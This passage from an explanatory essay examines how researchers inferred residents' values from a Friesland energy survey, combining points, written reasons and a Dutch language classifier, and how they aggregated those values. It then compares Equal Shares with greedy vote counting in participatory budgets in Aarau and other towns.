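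Suppose the only reason the resident in the table writes down concerns the market. Like one real participant, she writes that companies can come up with technical solutions but politicians should decide what happens where. An annotator would probably label this as leadership. Her points rank cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape above leadership, but she mentions none of them, so the market's 30 points can't count toward any of the three. Cost-effectiveness falls from 100 to 70, and cooperation falls from 80 to 50, which moves it from second place to fourth. Landscape stays at 70 because the matrix never linked it to the market. In her new ranking, cost-effectiveness and landscape tie for first, followed by leadership on 60, cooperation on 50 and self-determination on 30.

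The same rule changes nothing for a resident who mentions only cost. Cost-effectiveness is already at the top of everyone's ranking from points, so no value ranks above it and the analyst has nothing to delete. The matrix therefore stays the same in the textbook conflict, where a resident backs a green policy but talks only about money.

Method MO compares a resident's reasons with each other. Suppose she cites leadership to explain the points she gave the municipality, and self-determination to explain the points she gave to residents doing it themselves. Both values count as relevant to both options in the matrix, so her first explanation suggests that she ranks leadership above self-determination, and her second suggests the reverse. MO resolves this by assuming that each value is relevant only to the option she cited it for, so it deletes self-determination from the municipality's column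 and leadership from the residents' column. For the resident in the table, this would lower leadership from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, leaving her ranking unchanged. Across the survey, too, MO barely changed the rankings calculated from points alone.

Liscio and colleagues also ran MO, MC and TB in sequence, which they call the combined method. On average it reduced the number of 1s in a person's matrix from 21 to about 16. None of these corrections can help with the 500 participants who gave points but no reasons.

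### Do reasons show what people value?

This assumes that when points and reasons conflict, the reasons are better evidence of what people value. The justification is Scheffler's view that people treat what they value as a reason when they deliberate. Valuing in this sense is more than desiring, since people can value someone else's leadership skills without wanting those skills for themselves.

*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, a 2022 version of the same research by Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who values online privacy. She will probably bring up privacy when friends discuss the careless use of social media. She may still post a photo of herself speaking at a conference, because she cares more about recognition then. But if privacy never counted as a reason for her, she probably wouldn't value it.

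That seems right, but it supports less than the methods require. Scheffler's view is about how someone tends to deliberate over many occasions, whereas method MC relies on what a resident left out of a few short answers. If somebody asked Alice why she posted the photo, she might well mention only recognition, even though she also values privacy. A resident who leaves a value out of a text box may not care about it, but may equally have thought it too obvious to mention or wanted to finish the survey.

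The more basic objection is that people may invent their reasons afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements come from intuition, not reasoning. If so, a resident may dislike turbines at first sight and only then cite costs as the reason. Liscio and colleagues reply in a footnote that they study valuing as a deliberative process to support and legitimise participation, and are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions.

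Another PVE shows how hard it is to tell sincere reasons from rationalisations. Tilstra (2024), in *For Whose Benefit?*, studied 3,046 responses to a survey about the railway between Leiden and Dordrecht. People who lived in a municipality that might get a new station were more likely to choose that station, but they mostly justified their choice by the collective interest. Tilstra attributes this to locals knowing best how much their area needs a station. This is plausible, but the answers would look the same if locals wanted a convenient station and gave a more public-spirited reason, especially since the survey asked what the government should do. Tilstra also thinks that most participants formed their preferences on the spot, from information in the survey. If so, their reasons could be sincere but describe views they had only just formed.

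How much this matters depends on how the council will use the values. If it wants to justify a policy in public, the reasons residents give deserve weight whatever caused their choices, because residents can debate those reasons and hold the council to them. Liscio and colleagues' reply works well for this purpose. But they also want the values to guide similar decisions later, and that requires knowing what caused residents' choices. A council that believes residents opposed a wind farm because of its cost may offer a cheaper one next year and meet the same opposition if cost was not the cause.

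### Comparing the methods with human judges

To test the methods, Liscio and colleagues asked two people who knew the survey to read participants' points and reasons and judge which of two values each participant ranked higher. The judges could also say that the values were equal or that they didn't know. They didn't see the methods' estimates, and they judged only pairs of values on which the methods had produced different rankings.

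The judges made 1,047 comparisons and had an opinion in 766 of them. Both judges gave an opinion on 269 comparisons and agreed on 122 of them (45%). Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.247. The main results come from the 122 comparisons on which the judges agreed. The combined method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as method C did. In the 2022 version, which used a slightly different matrix, the figure was 3.31 times. Method M did nearly as well as the combined method, MC also beat C clearly, and MO did slightly worse than C.

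This is good evidence that the reasons contain information that the points lack, at least as readers see it, but much weaker evidence that the combined method finds out what people value. Method C was easy to beat because it puts cost-effectiveness first for everyone. The judges could see the written reasons, so methods that rely on those reasons had an advantage. Liscio and colleagues also chose the order of the steps in the combined method partly because it gave better results than the alternative they tried. And they left out the 147 comparisons on which the judges disagreed, which were presumably the harder ones.

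Method M and the combined method matched the judges about equally well, but they ranked the population's values differently. On average, leadership came first of the five values under method M but fourth under the combined method, where it was statistically level with self-determination and cooperation. A council using method M would conclude that residents want somebody to take charge above all, while a council using the combined method would conclude that they care more about money and landscape. The test can't show which conclusion to believe. The choice of method also affects any collective result, since an aggregation rule would have to combine the individual rankings that the method produces.

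### Asking the residents who look most inconsistent

A municipality can settle a conflict by asking the person concerned, but it can't interview everyone, and many residents will not want to answer more questions. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed starting with the people whose points and reasons conflict the most.

They measure the conflict by the Kemeny distance between a person's ranking from points alone (method C) and from reasons alone (method M):

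$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} |x_{jk} - y_{jk}|$$

In the ranking from points, $x_{jk}$ is 1 if value $j$ is above value $k$, −1 if it is below and 0 if they tie, and $y_{jk}$ is the same for the ranking from reasons. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if it ties in only one of them. Five values make ten pairs, so the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

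The plan was to combine these follow-up questions with a text classifier, a language model trained to recognise the five values in written reasons. The classifier labels everyone's reasons, the software calculates the distances, and the people with the largest distances say whether the system has interpreted them correctly. Their corrections become training data, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of active learning, in which a system selects the training examples that are expected to improve it most.

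The researchers simulated the residents' answers by hiding the annotators' labels and revealing them as though the selected participants had supplied them. The classifier started with the reasons of 10% of the participants, and each round added those of 39 more people. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding 39 people picked at random each round, or the 145 reasons the classifier was least certain about. With all three approaches, the classifier improved quickly and came close to the best achievable result once it had seen about 30% of the reasons. Choosing the most inconsistent people was not significantly better than choosing at random.

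The Kemeny distance helps explain why. The resident in the table wrote only one reason, which mentions leadership, so her ranking from reasons puts leadership first and ties the other four values. Her points put three values above leadership, and those three reversals add 6 to the distance. Her points also rank the four tied values in a definite order, which adds another 6, one for each pair. Half of her distance of 12 therefore comes from comparisons between values she never mentioned. The survey average was 8.0, so a single short answer is enough to make her look unusually inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues found that their strategy kept picking people who had written fewer reasons than average, which gave the classifier less to learn from.

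That average of 8.0 also comes from the annotators' own labels. Points and reasons thus differ widely even when people rather than software read the reasons, so a large distance is a poor sign that the classifier has misread someone. But the experiment could only show a benefit from finding misreadings. It couldn't test whether people who see the conflict in their own answers would think again and change their points or explain them better, as the researchers hope.

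### Would a better language model help?

The classifier was RobBERT, a 2020 Dutch language model with about 125 million parameters. Its F1 score was 0.64, where 1 means that a classifier finds every value in the text and never reports one that isn't there. Two English models of similar size scored 0.65 on translations of the answers. All three models are from an earlier generation, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would identify values in the same answers.

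The mistakes affected the estimates. When the researchers replaced the annotators' labels with RobBERT's, the combined method's rankings moved by an average Kemeny distance of 1.88, roughly the effect of swapping one pair of values per person. The effect would probably be larger on new answers, because RobBERT had trained on the reasons it was labelling. A more accurate model would remove some of this error. It could also record whether a value counts for or against an option, an approach Liscio and colleagues note in 2024 work by Sorensen and colleagues. Then the answer from the resident who found the municipality too beautiful for energy exports would no longer count as evidence that landscape is a reason to export energy.

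But the two judges read the answers themselves and still disagreed on more than half of the comparisons they shared. A language model that read as well as they did would have only the same short texts to work from, and researchers would have no agreed answers to check its rankings against. Liscio and colleagues suggest letting participants correct their estimated rankings directly. A resident could then say that she does care about the landscape but hadn't thought to mention it.

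## Turning the Friesland answers into collective values

The combined method produced a value system for each of the 876 people who explained their points. Each system consists of a ranking of the five values and an adjusted table of values and options. A municipality can't do much with 876 value systems, so analysts could give it either one that is meant to represent everybody or several that each represent a group. Researchers have tried both with this survey.

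### One value system for everyone

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system that is closest to all the individual ones. What counts as closest depends on a number $p$. For a single weight, the method picks the collective weight $s$ that minimises

$$\left(\sum_i |x_i - s|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $x_i$ is the weight that resident $i$ gives the value. The higher $p$ is, the more the large gaps count. Suppose three residents give landscape weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9:

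| $p$ | Collective weight | Gaps to the three residents | Total gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

With $p = 1$, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian, the method minimises the total gap and picks the median. With $p = 2$, it picks the mean. With infinite $p$, which they call egalitarian, it minimises the largest gap and picks the midpoint between the two extremes.

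These names are slightly misleading, because the method measures how close the collective weight is to each resident's weight, not how satisfied the residents are. The resident at 0.9 is far from a collective weight of 0.2, but if both weights lead to the same energy policy, she loses nothing. When $p$ is infinite, the number of people who hold each view also has no effect. If 97 more residents joined, all with a weight of 0.1, the median would fall to 0.1 and the mean to 0.11, but the egalitarian weight would stay at 0.5.

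Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, argue that outliers sometimes deserve this much influence. Replacing stairs with ramps matters enormously to a few residents and hardly at all to the rest, so it may never get funding under a rule that follows the majority. That is a good reason to protect people with a lot at stake, but a resident's answers can also differ from everyone else's because she has an unusual opinion or exaggerated it.

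### What the municipality would learn

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 795 value systems from the survey. The table shows each value's collective rank, from 1 (top) to 5 (bottom).

| $p$ | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| infinite | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

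With infinite $p$, every value is ranked third, midway between top and bottom. This reduces the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the collective one from three places to two, but the municipality learns nothing about what residents value. The other two rankings at least put cost-effectiveness and landscape ahead of the rest. However, cost-effectiveness had an advantage that no choice of $p$ corrects, because the starting matrix linked it to all six options.

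The collective tables showing which values are relevant to which options are odder. With $p = 1$ every entry is 0, as if no value were relevant to any option, and with infinite $p$ every entry is 0.5. With $p = 2$ each entry is the share of residents for whom the value was relevant to the option. For 45% of residents, leadership was relevant to the municipality taking the lead. For 40%, self-determination was relevant to residents doing it themselves, and for 35%, landscape was relevant to large-scale generation in a few places. No other share exceeds 18%.

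The zeros appear because none of these shares reaches half. But the shares add up to only 2.8 links per person, whereas Liscio and colleagues reported that their combined method left about 16. The total for each value is within 10% of the number of times the annotators found it in the written reasons. The individual tables therefore seem to record only the values that people mentioned, so a resident who left a text box empty is counted as linking no value to that option. If so, the utilitarian result mostly reflects how little people wrote. The table of shares still summarizes what they did write reasonably well, and it is probably the most useful of these results to show a council.

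The choice of $p$ can also reverse a conclusion. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined data from 34 European countries, weighted by population, on whether people considered religion important. Permissiveness, their label for the opposing value, came out ahead when $p$ was 1 or 2, and religiosity came out ahead when $p$ was 3 or more. When $p$ is infinite, the population weights have no effect, and religiosity scores 0.58, halfway between the Czech Republic (0.22) and Georgia (0.94). An official who sees the results before choosing $p$ can therefore sometimes decide which value comes out ahead.

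### Several agreements instead of one

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) object that a single value system may represent nobody when people differ widely. In their method, each person has a limit on how far they will concede, and people who are too far apart end up in different groups with different agreements.

In each round of the method, the software moves every resident's table and weights a little towards those of the people she is linked to, and a little back towards her own originals. The pull towards her originals is stronger for values she weights heavily. The software then updates the links, connecting two residents only if their current tables and their current weights both differ by less than the stricter of the two residents' limits. The pull towards the originals fades over time, so residents who remain connected eventually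 settle on the same table and weights.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define the limit as how far an agreement may depart from a person's own values, but the update rule only compares residents' current positions with each other. An agreement can therefore spread along a chain. Suppose five residents have weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each has a limit of 0.25. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, and if the links hold, all five end up with one agreement, which must be at least 0.4 from somebody's original weight.

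The researchers gave every Friesland resident the same limit, without asking residents for their own. They tried four settings for it, based on the distances between all pairs of residents. The lower quartile of those distances produced 45 groups, the median 8, the upper quartile 3 and the maximum 1. One of the 45 groups was large and many of the others contained a single person, so the residents did not form 45 communities.

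Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups. They ranked the six options for each group with a standard formula that scores an option by its closeness to an imaginary ideal:

| Group | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residents | Large-scale |
| 2 | Market | Municipality, residents |
| 3 | Supplying the country | Municipality, residents, market, large-scale |
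| 4 | Municipality, large-scale, storage, supplying the country | Residents |
| 5 | Municipality, residents | Market |
| 6 | Large-scale, storage | Supplying the country |
| 7 | Market | Municipality, large-scale, storage |
| 8 | Supplying the country | Residents |

Supplying energy to the rest of the country is the first choice of groups 3 and 8 and the last choice of group 6.

### Does a closer fit mean more satisfaction?

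These rankings are hard to reconcile with the points people gave. In the totals from Spruit and Mouter, supplying the country and leaving it to the market were the two least popular options, yet one or the other comes first in four of the eight groups. Those groups may be tiny, but Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues don't give their sizes. The rankings may also be wrong. They are based on the estimated values, not the points, and a value's relevance to an option counts as support for it, even though a resident may have cited that value as a reason against the option.

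Comparing each group's ranking with its members' points would help settle this. Abia and colleagues propose a similar standard, minimal decision divergence, which requires a collective value system to produce decisions as close as possible to those that individuals' own value systems would produce. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present their limits as a way to meet this standard, but the limits apply to values and tables, not to decisions.

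The researchers report that several agreements substantially improve individual "utilities". A resident's utility is based on the negative of the squared gap between her value system and her group's, and smaller groups shrink that gap almost automatically. With the three residents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the squared gaps add up to 0.38 if everyone shares one average. Putting the first two in a group at 0.15 and leaving the third alone cuts the total to 0.005, and giving each resident a separate group cuts it to zero. These reductions don't show that anybody would be happier with the resulting policy. The researchers also compared their method only with $p = 1$ and infinite $p$, not with $p = 2$, which minimises squared gaps.

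Their formula also favours people who care intensely about one thing, and it rewards exaggeration. It divides each gap by one minus the resident's own weight before squaring it, so the squared gap of the resident at 0.9 counts 81 times as much as that of the resident at 0.1. If there are five values and each resident spreads the rest of her weight evenly over the other four, a single agreement among the three would give landscape a weight of about 0.87, compared with 0.4 under a plain average. Weights based on rankings of five values are probably never as lopsided as in this example, so the effect in Friesland was likely much smaller.

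*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a better way to judge a set of groups. The method measures how often a group's value system matches its members' stated choices, and how much the two most similar groups disagree about those choices. The first measure tends to improve as the number of groups grows, but the second falls to zero if two groups would choose identically. Ideally, the test would rely on choices that weren't used to form the groups.

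Even if the groups are well chosen, a council still has to choose a policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which would work if members of a group lived near each other. (They also suggest targeting election campaigns at the groups, which people answering a public consultation might not have expected.) For a policy that covers the whole municipality, the council would again need an aggregation rule, this time to combine the eight agreements. Giving each group an equal say could give one resident as much influence as several hundred others.

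In Friesland, the residents' forum had already dealt with this by writing a single piece of advice, which it sent to the council in September 2020 (Gemeente Súdwest-Fryslân, 2021). The title of Burgerforum gemeente Súdwest-Fryslân's *De energietransitie als ‘samenbeschikking’ van gemeente en Mienskip* (2021) replaces "self" in the Dutch word for self-determination with "together", and describes the energy transition as something the municipality and the community decide jointly. This combines the two most popular options in the survey. Averaging value systems can show that both options have support, but someone still has to work out how to combine them.

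### Are there groups to find?

The several-agreements method returns however many groups the limits imply, so it can divide a population even when its views vary smoothly. *How to build a campfire?* (Van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear groups among the 635 participants in a PVE about replacing natural gas heating in one part of Utrecht. Participants divided 45 points among nine statements about matters such as cost, equality and freedom of choice. They then set three sliders, one of which ran from shared to individual heating systems, and could see the consequences on screen. The researchers looked for groups using latent-class analysis, a method for detecting hidden types of respondent. Older people, homeowners and the highly educated were overrepresented, so the participants may have been more alike than their neighbours.

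Participants who gave the most points to low costs still generally chose individual heating, although the screen showed that it cost more. They justified this with ideals such as freedom of choice. Cost-effectiveness comes first or ties for first in the Friesland rankings unless $p$ is infinite, so a council using them might wrongly conclude that residents will accept whatever is cheapest.

Van Uffelen and colleagues also argue that adding up preferences can't establish what is just, since people may be misinformed or self-interested, and some of those affected take no part. People in this project may well have been misinformed. At its final workshop, 7 of 12 people thought heat pumps would be the cheapest solution for the neighbourhood, but shared heat networks had the lowest total investment costs in the researchers' rough model.

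### Different governments, different values

The values people appear to hold may also depend on who is asking. *Who is listening?* (De Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) compares seven PVEs in which 28,000 people advised Dutch governments on how to meet sustainable energy targets. In the two national surveys, participants often mentioned security of supply and climate protection, and wind and solar power on land ranked in the upper half of the options. In the regional and local surveys, most participants put other values first, such as the landscape, local identity and health, and wind and solar power on land mostly ranked near the bottom.

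People may apply different standards when they advise a ministry than when they advise their own village, but the surveys also asked different things. The ministry's survey asked how much instability and insecurity in the energy system was acceptable, so participants could be expected to write about security. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Asking the same people both the national and the local question would help separate the two explanations. Until somebody does, it is safest to read the Friesland rankings as advice to one municipality about six options, not as a list of values to reuse elsewhere.

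Politicians don't always read results that cautiously. In Eemnes, an alderman told regional media the survey confirmed that residents did not want wind turbines, though the report's conclusion was less blunt. An official in Wijk bij Duurstede found a simpler result useful, namely that only about a quarter of the population was outspokenly against turbines, far fewer than one would have guessed from the public argument.

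## Participatory budgeting in Aarau and the choice of counting rule

The Swiss town of Aarau asked its residents which projects it should pay for, an easier question than the one Súdwest-Fryslân had asked. Nobody had to estimate the residents' values, because the town spent the money according to their votes. But it still needed a rule for counting those votes. The town funded 17 projects under the rule it chose, and would have funded 7 from the same ballots under the rule that most cities use.

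Participatory budgeting, as this kind of process is called, began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, describe how Aarau ran its first one in 2023, with 50,000 Swiss francs to spend. Residents sent in 161 ideas. The town dropped some, merged others and put 33 on the ballot. The 1,703 voters included teenagers, foreign nationals and people who only worked in Aarau. (About 14,300 residents can vote in ordinary elections, so turnout was low by that standard.)

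Each voter divided 10 points among at least three projects. Pournaras explains in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) that without this minimum, people could have put all their points on one favourite, which would have turned the vote into an ordinary single-choice election.

### Two ways to count

Most cities use the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of popularity and skips any that don't fit in the remaining budget. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) illustrates a flaw in this rule with a town whose four districts have 10,000, 9,900, 9,800 and 9,700 voters. Everyone votes for all the projects in their own district and no others. If each district has enough projects to use up the budget, the largest district gets all the money, even though it has only about a quarter of the voters.

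Aarau used the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters, as virtual money.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough virtual money between them to pay the full cost.
3. Fund the one that costs its supporters least per unit of satisfaction, and deduct the cost from their money. Supporters who can't afford their part pay whatever they have left, and the others make up the difference.
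4. Repeat until no remaining project is affordable.

In symbols, a project $p$ with cost $c_p$ is affordable at price $q$ if

$$\sum_i \min\left(b_i,\; q \cdot u_i(p)\right) = c_p$$

where $b_i$ is the money that voter $i$ has left and $u_i(p)$ is the satisfaction that voter $i$ would get from the project. The rule picks the project with the lowest $q$.

Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six back projects A, B and C, which cost 30, 30 and 40. The other four back only project D, which costs 40. A voter's satisfaction is the number of funded projects they back.

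The greedy rule funds A, B and C, which have six votes each and use up the whole budget, so D loses. Under Equal Shares, every voter starts with 10. A and B would each cost their supporters 5 per person, C about 6.67 and D 10. The rule funds A and then B, which leaves their six supporters with nothing to spend on C. The other four voters still have 10 each, exactly enough to fund D.

Total satisfaction is 18 under the greedy rule and 16 under Equal Shares, so a utilitarian would prefer the greedy result. But the greedy rule leaves four out of ten people with nothing, while everyone gets something under Equal Shares.

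The result can change if satisfaction is measured differently. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* that cities using Equal Shares normally measure satisfaction by the cost of the funded projects a voter backs, not by their number. Under that measure, A, B and C tie for first place. If C wins the tie, its six supporters have 20 left between them, too little for A or B. The other four voters still buy D, and 20 goes unspent.

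In practice, Equal Shares can leave much of the budget unspent. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, applied it to past votes in Polish cities. When all of a city's projects competed together, it spent only 32% of the budget on average, because much of the virtual money ended up with voters who couldn't afford anything else they wanted. The usual remedy is to rerun the rule, giving every voter slightly more virtual money each time, until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. This raised spending to 98%. The greedy rule can then spend what remains, and Pournaras and colleagues report that Aarau's procedure included this step.

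### What Equal Shares guarantees

Justified representation is a minimum standard for treating groups fairly. If a group of voters all back the same project, and it costs no more than their proportional share of the budget, the standard requires that at least one of them backs a project that gets funded. The greedy result in the example fails this standard because D's supporters are 40% of the voters and D costs 40% of the budget, but none of them backs a funded project.

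Equal Shares always passes. Suppose it had stopped without funding any project that a member of such a group backed. Voters pay only for projects they back, so the group's members would still have their full shares of the money. Together they could afford their project, so the rule would not have stopped. The argument still holds if the virtual money is increased, because that only makes the project easier to afford.

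A stronger standard, extended justified representation, covers groups that agree on several projects. It requires at least one member of each such group to be as satisfied as they would be with any set of projects that the group agrees on and could pay for with its share. Nelissen notes that Equal Shares meets this standard "up to one project", meaning it may fall short by at most one project. The standard requires only one member of a group to be satisfied, and it does not protect a minority whose votes are scattered over many projects.

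### What changed in Aarau

The 17 winners in Aarau included five of the seven projects that the greedy rule would have funded. The other two were expensive. "Wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project, with support from 34% of voters, but would have cost 40% of the budget. "Open Children Studio" came sixth and would have cost 18%. Equal Shares instead funded 12 cheaper projects, which represented 75% of voters by the researchers' measure, compared with 50% for the two expensive ones. Five districts got more projects than they would have under the greedy rule, and none got fewer.

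This comparison is a recount, so it can't show what would have happened if Aarau had announced the greedy rule in advance. The town had told people that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a summary of the vote. Relative to the budget, the average project on the ballot cost about half as much as in 345 earlier votes elsewhere. Under the greedy rule, residents might have proposed bigger projects and voted differently.

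The 17 winning projects did not overwhelm the people who had to carry them out. By the end of 2024, they had finished nine and had more time to finish another five. The other three had fallen through, mainly because they were unfeasible or too expensive.

### Did residents think it was fair?

Pournaras and colleagues surveyed residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred Equal Shares to the greedy rule rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who thought it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. Even people who had voted for "Wild bees' paradise" tended to favour Equal Shares.

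These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The first survey asked about a simple invented vote and the second about Aarau's real results, so both the questions and the residents' experience changed between surveys. There was no comparison group whose vote was counted by the greedy rule. The people who answered both surveys were volunteers and probably keener than average. The reported p-value for the jump from 45% to 89% is 0.028. A comparison of even a hundred individuals would give a far smaller p-value, so the percentages may come from very few people or from averages over subgroups.

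But in the same survey, only 41% thought it fair that popular projects are harder to fund under Equal Shares. Perhaps people liked the list of winners better than the principle behind it.

Yang and colleagues provide some independent support. They showed 180 students in Zurich two results of a simulated vote, labelled only A and B. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the Equal Shares result 3.6 for fairness and the greedy result 3.0. After an explanation, the ratings were 3.9 and 3.0. Students rated the greedy result as fairer when it funded more of the projects they had chosen, but there was no significant link of this kind for Equal Shares. However, every project in the experiment cost either 5,000 or 10,000 francs out of a budget of 60,000, so nobody had to accept the loss of a popular project as expensive as "Wild bees' paradise".

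### Are popular projects sacrificed?

Supporters of "Wild bees' paradise" can complain that it lost even though only two projects were more popular. But the project cost 40% of the money and only a third of the voters supported it, so their entire original share would not have covered it. The rest would have had to come from people who preferred something else.

That is a good reply if the budget belongs equally to everyone who votes. It is less convincing for projects that a town can only buy whole. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, recounted 345 elections that had used the greedy rule. On average, Equal Shares cut public space's share of spending by 7 percentage points, greenery's by 6, and public transport and roads' by 5, while the shares for welfare, education and culture rose. Pournaras suggests splitting large projects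 into stages and funding them over several years. This would work for a network of bike lanes, but not for a footbridge, which can't be used until it is finished.

A project can also lose because its supporters like other projects. In the Polish town of Wieliczka, which used Equal Shares two months before Aarau, an outdoor "green lesson" project cost 50,000 zł, but its supporters had only 49,998 zł left between them. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) explains that most of them had also voted for a flowering meadow or a scheme to restore green areas, and had paid towards those. If a few had not voted for the meadow, the lesson might have won, and the meadow might still have won too.

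This gives voters a reason to hide some of what they want. In *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) propose telling the supporters of each losing project how close it came, including whether it would have won if some of them had not voted for its rivals. That would help people understand the result, but it would also teach campaigners to ask supporters to vote only for their project. The greedy rule has a similar weakness, since a vote for a rival can push it ahead of the voter's favourite.

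### Wieliczka, Amsterdam and later votes

In Wieliczka, 6,586 people voted on how to spend a million zł. Equal Shares funded 30 of the 64 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded 23. Under Equal Shares, 18% of voters got none of the projects they had voted for, compared with 28% under the greedy rule. The average voter got 1.61 of their chosen projects instead of 1.47.

Nelissen's recount of 35 Amsterdam votes, all held under a version of the greedy rule, found smaller gains. Equal Shares would have moved 17–21% of the budget, depending on the method used to spend the leftover money. The proportion of voters with at least one winning project would have risen from 94% to 96% or 97%. In a vote of median size, with about 3,000 voters, roughly 70 more people would have had a winning project. Average satisfaction would have fallen slightly. In one typical case, 11 small projects would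 have replaced one garden costing €59,000.

Satisfaction rose in Wieliczka and fell in Amsterdam partly because the analysts measured it differently. In Wieliczka they counted winning projects, which favours a rule that funds many small ones. In Amsterdam, Nelissen counted the money spent on winning projects, which favours a rule that funds large ones. The proportion of voters who had none of their chosen projects funded avoids this problem, and it fell in both places. It may have fallen further in Wieliczka because half of the voters there chose only one project and so had only one chance to win.

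Świecie, another Polish town, adopted Equal Shares later in 2023 and funded 17 of 22 projects, where the greedy rule would have funded 9. Again a popular project lost. It was second on the list, and 24% of voters backed it, but it would have taken 37% of the budget. Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have since also used Equal Shares. Pabulib, an online library of budget votes from 30 cities, has added a tool that compares the official winners of many votes with the winners under Equal Shares.

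### How the ballot changes what people seem to want

A counting rule can only use what the ballot records, and towns have to ask for something simpler than people's full preferences. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that asking for full preferences is impractical because the number of possible sets of projects grows exponentially with the length of the list. Aarau's 33 projects can form more than eight billion sets, although many would exceed the budget.

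Yang and colleagues had the students vote on the same 24 projects in six formats before showing them the simulated results. The table shows how one student split their vote in five of those formats. A first place in the ranking counts as five points, a second place as four, and so on.

| Project | Approve any number | Choose 5 | Divide 5 points | Divide 10 points | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
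| Bike lanes | 12.5% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| Multicultural festival | 12.5% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| Night buses | 12.5% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Free bathing area | 12.5% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| More trees | 12.5% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Three others, each | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An analyst who saw only the first column would conclude that this student cared equally about eight projects. The third column suggests that the student doesn't care about trees, and the fourth that trees matter as much as night buses. All of these ballots are honest, and the student's preferences may not have changed between them.

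Some choices changed even when the task stayed almost the same. The students had to select five projects twice, the second time to rank them. Only 41% picked the same five both times, and another 36% changed just one. As with the kidney questions, many of these changes were probably between options that seemed about equally good.

Most of the differences disappeared when Yang and colleagues added up the votes. Five of the six formats gave the projects similar shares of the total, while the sixth, which let voters approve any number of projects, spread support more evenly. The counting rule affected the winners more than the format did. Switching between two formats changed the outcome for an average of 1.7 projects under the greedy rule and 1.1 under Equal Shares.

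Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) found a bigger contrast in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*. They recruited about 1,800 people online to vote in one of four invented elections, with each person using one of six ballot formats. The winners often depended on the format under the greedy rule but were almost the same in every format under Equal Shares. The Equal Shares winners also rarely changed when the researchers counted only a random quarter to half of the ballots.

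This stability is useful to a town with low turnout, but it doesn't show that the right projects win. Equal Shares rarely funded expensive projects in this experiment, perhaps because Fairstein and colleagues treated every approved project as equally satisfying regardless of cost. A rule that nearly always picks cheap projects will give stable results even if voters would prefer an expensive one. Also, the people who stay home in a real vote are not a random sample.

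Participants in the two experiments also liked different formats. Fairstein and colleagues' participants thought choosing up to five projects expressed their preferences best. Yang and colleagues' students preferred ranking five projects or dividing ten points among them. Only the students had tried the alternatives, so their opinion is better evidence, though they were a narrower group.

In budget-limited voting, also called knapsack voting, each person chooses a set of projects that the budget could pay for. Under this method, an Aarau voter who picked "Wild bees' paradise" would have had only 30,000 francs left for other projects. Voters therefore face the same trade-off as the town, whereas in approval voting they can tick expensive projects without giving up others. According to *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020), Boston used knapsack voting for a youth vote in 2016.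 In Fairstein and colleagues' experiment, it was fairly easy to use and made the greedy rule's results more stable.

### What a budget vote leaves out

A vote like Aarau's shows which projects people support when they can't support everything, but not why. The same is true of the points in Friesland. Aarau's ballot included no question about voters' reasons.

The ballot can't record opposition either. A resident who thinks a project would ruin her street gives it zero points, as does a resident who never noticed it. Both counting rules also add up satisfaction one project at a time. Fairstein and colleagues give the example of a voter who wants one new library and would accept either of two sites. If she votes for both, either rule will treat two libraries as twice as good as one.

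It is also risky to infer values from the list of winners, because Equal Shares can favour cheap projects even when voters don't. Aarau's cheap winners therefore don't necessarily show that its residents value thrift. The students in Zurich said that cost hardly mattered to their choices, rating its importance at 2 out of 5.

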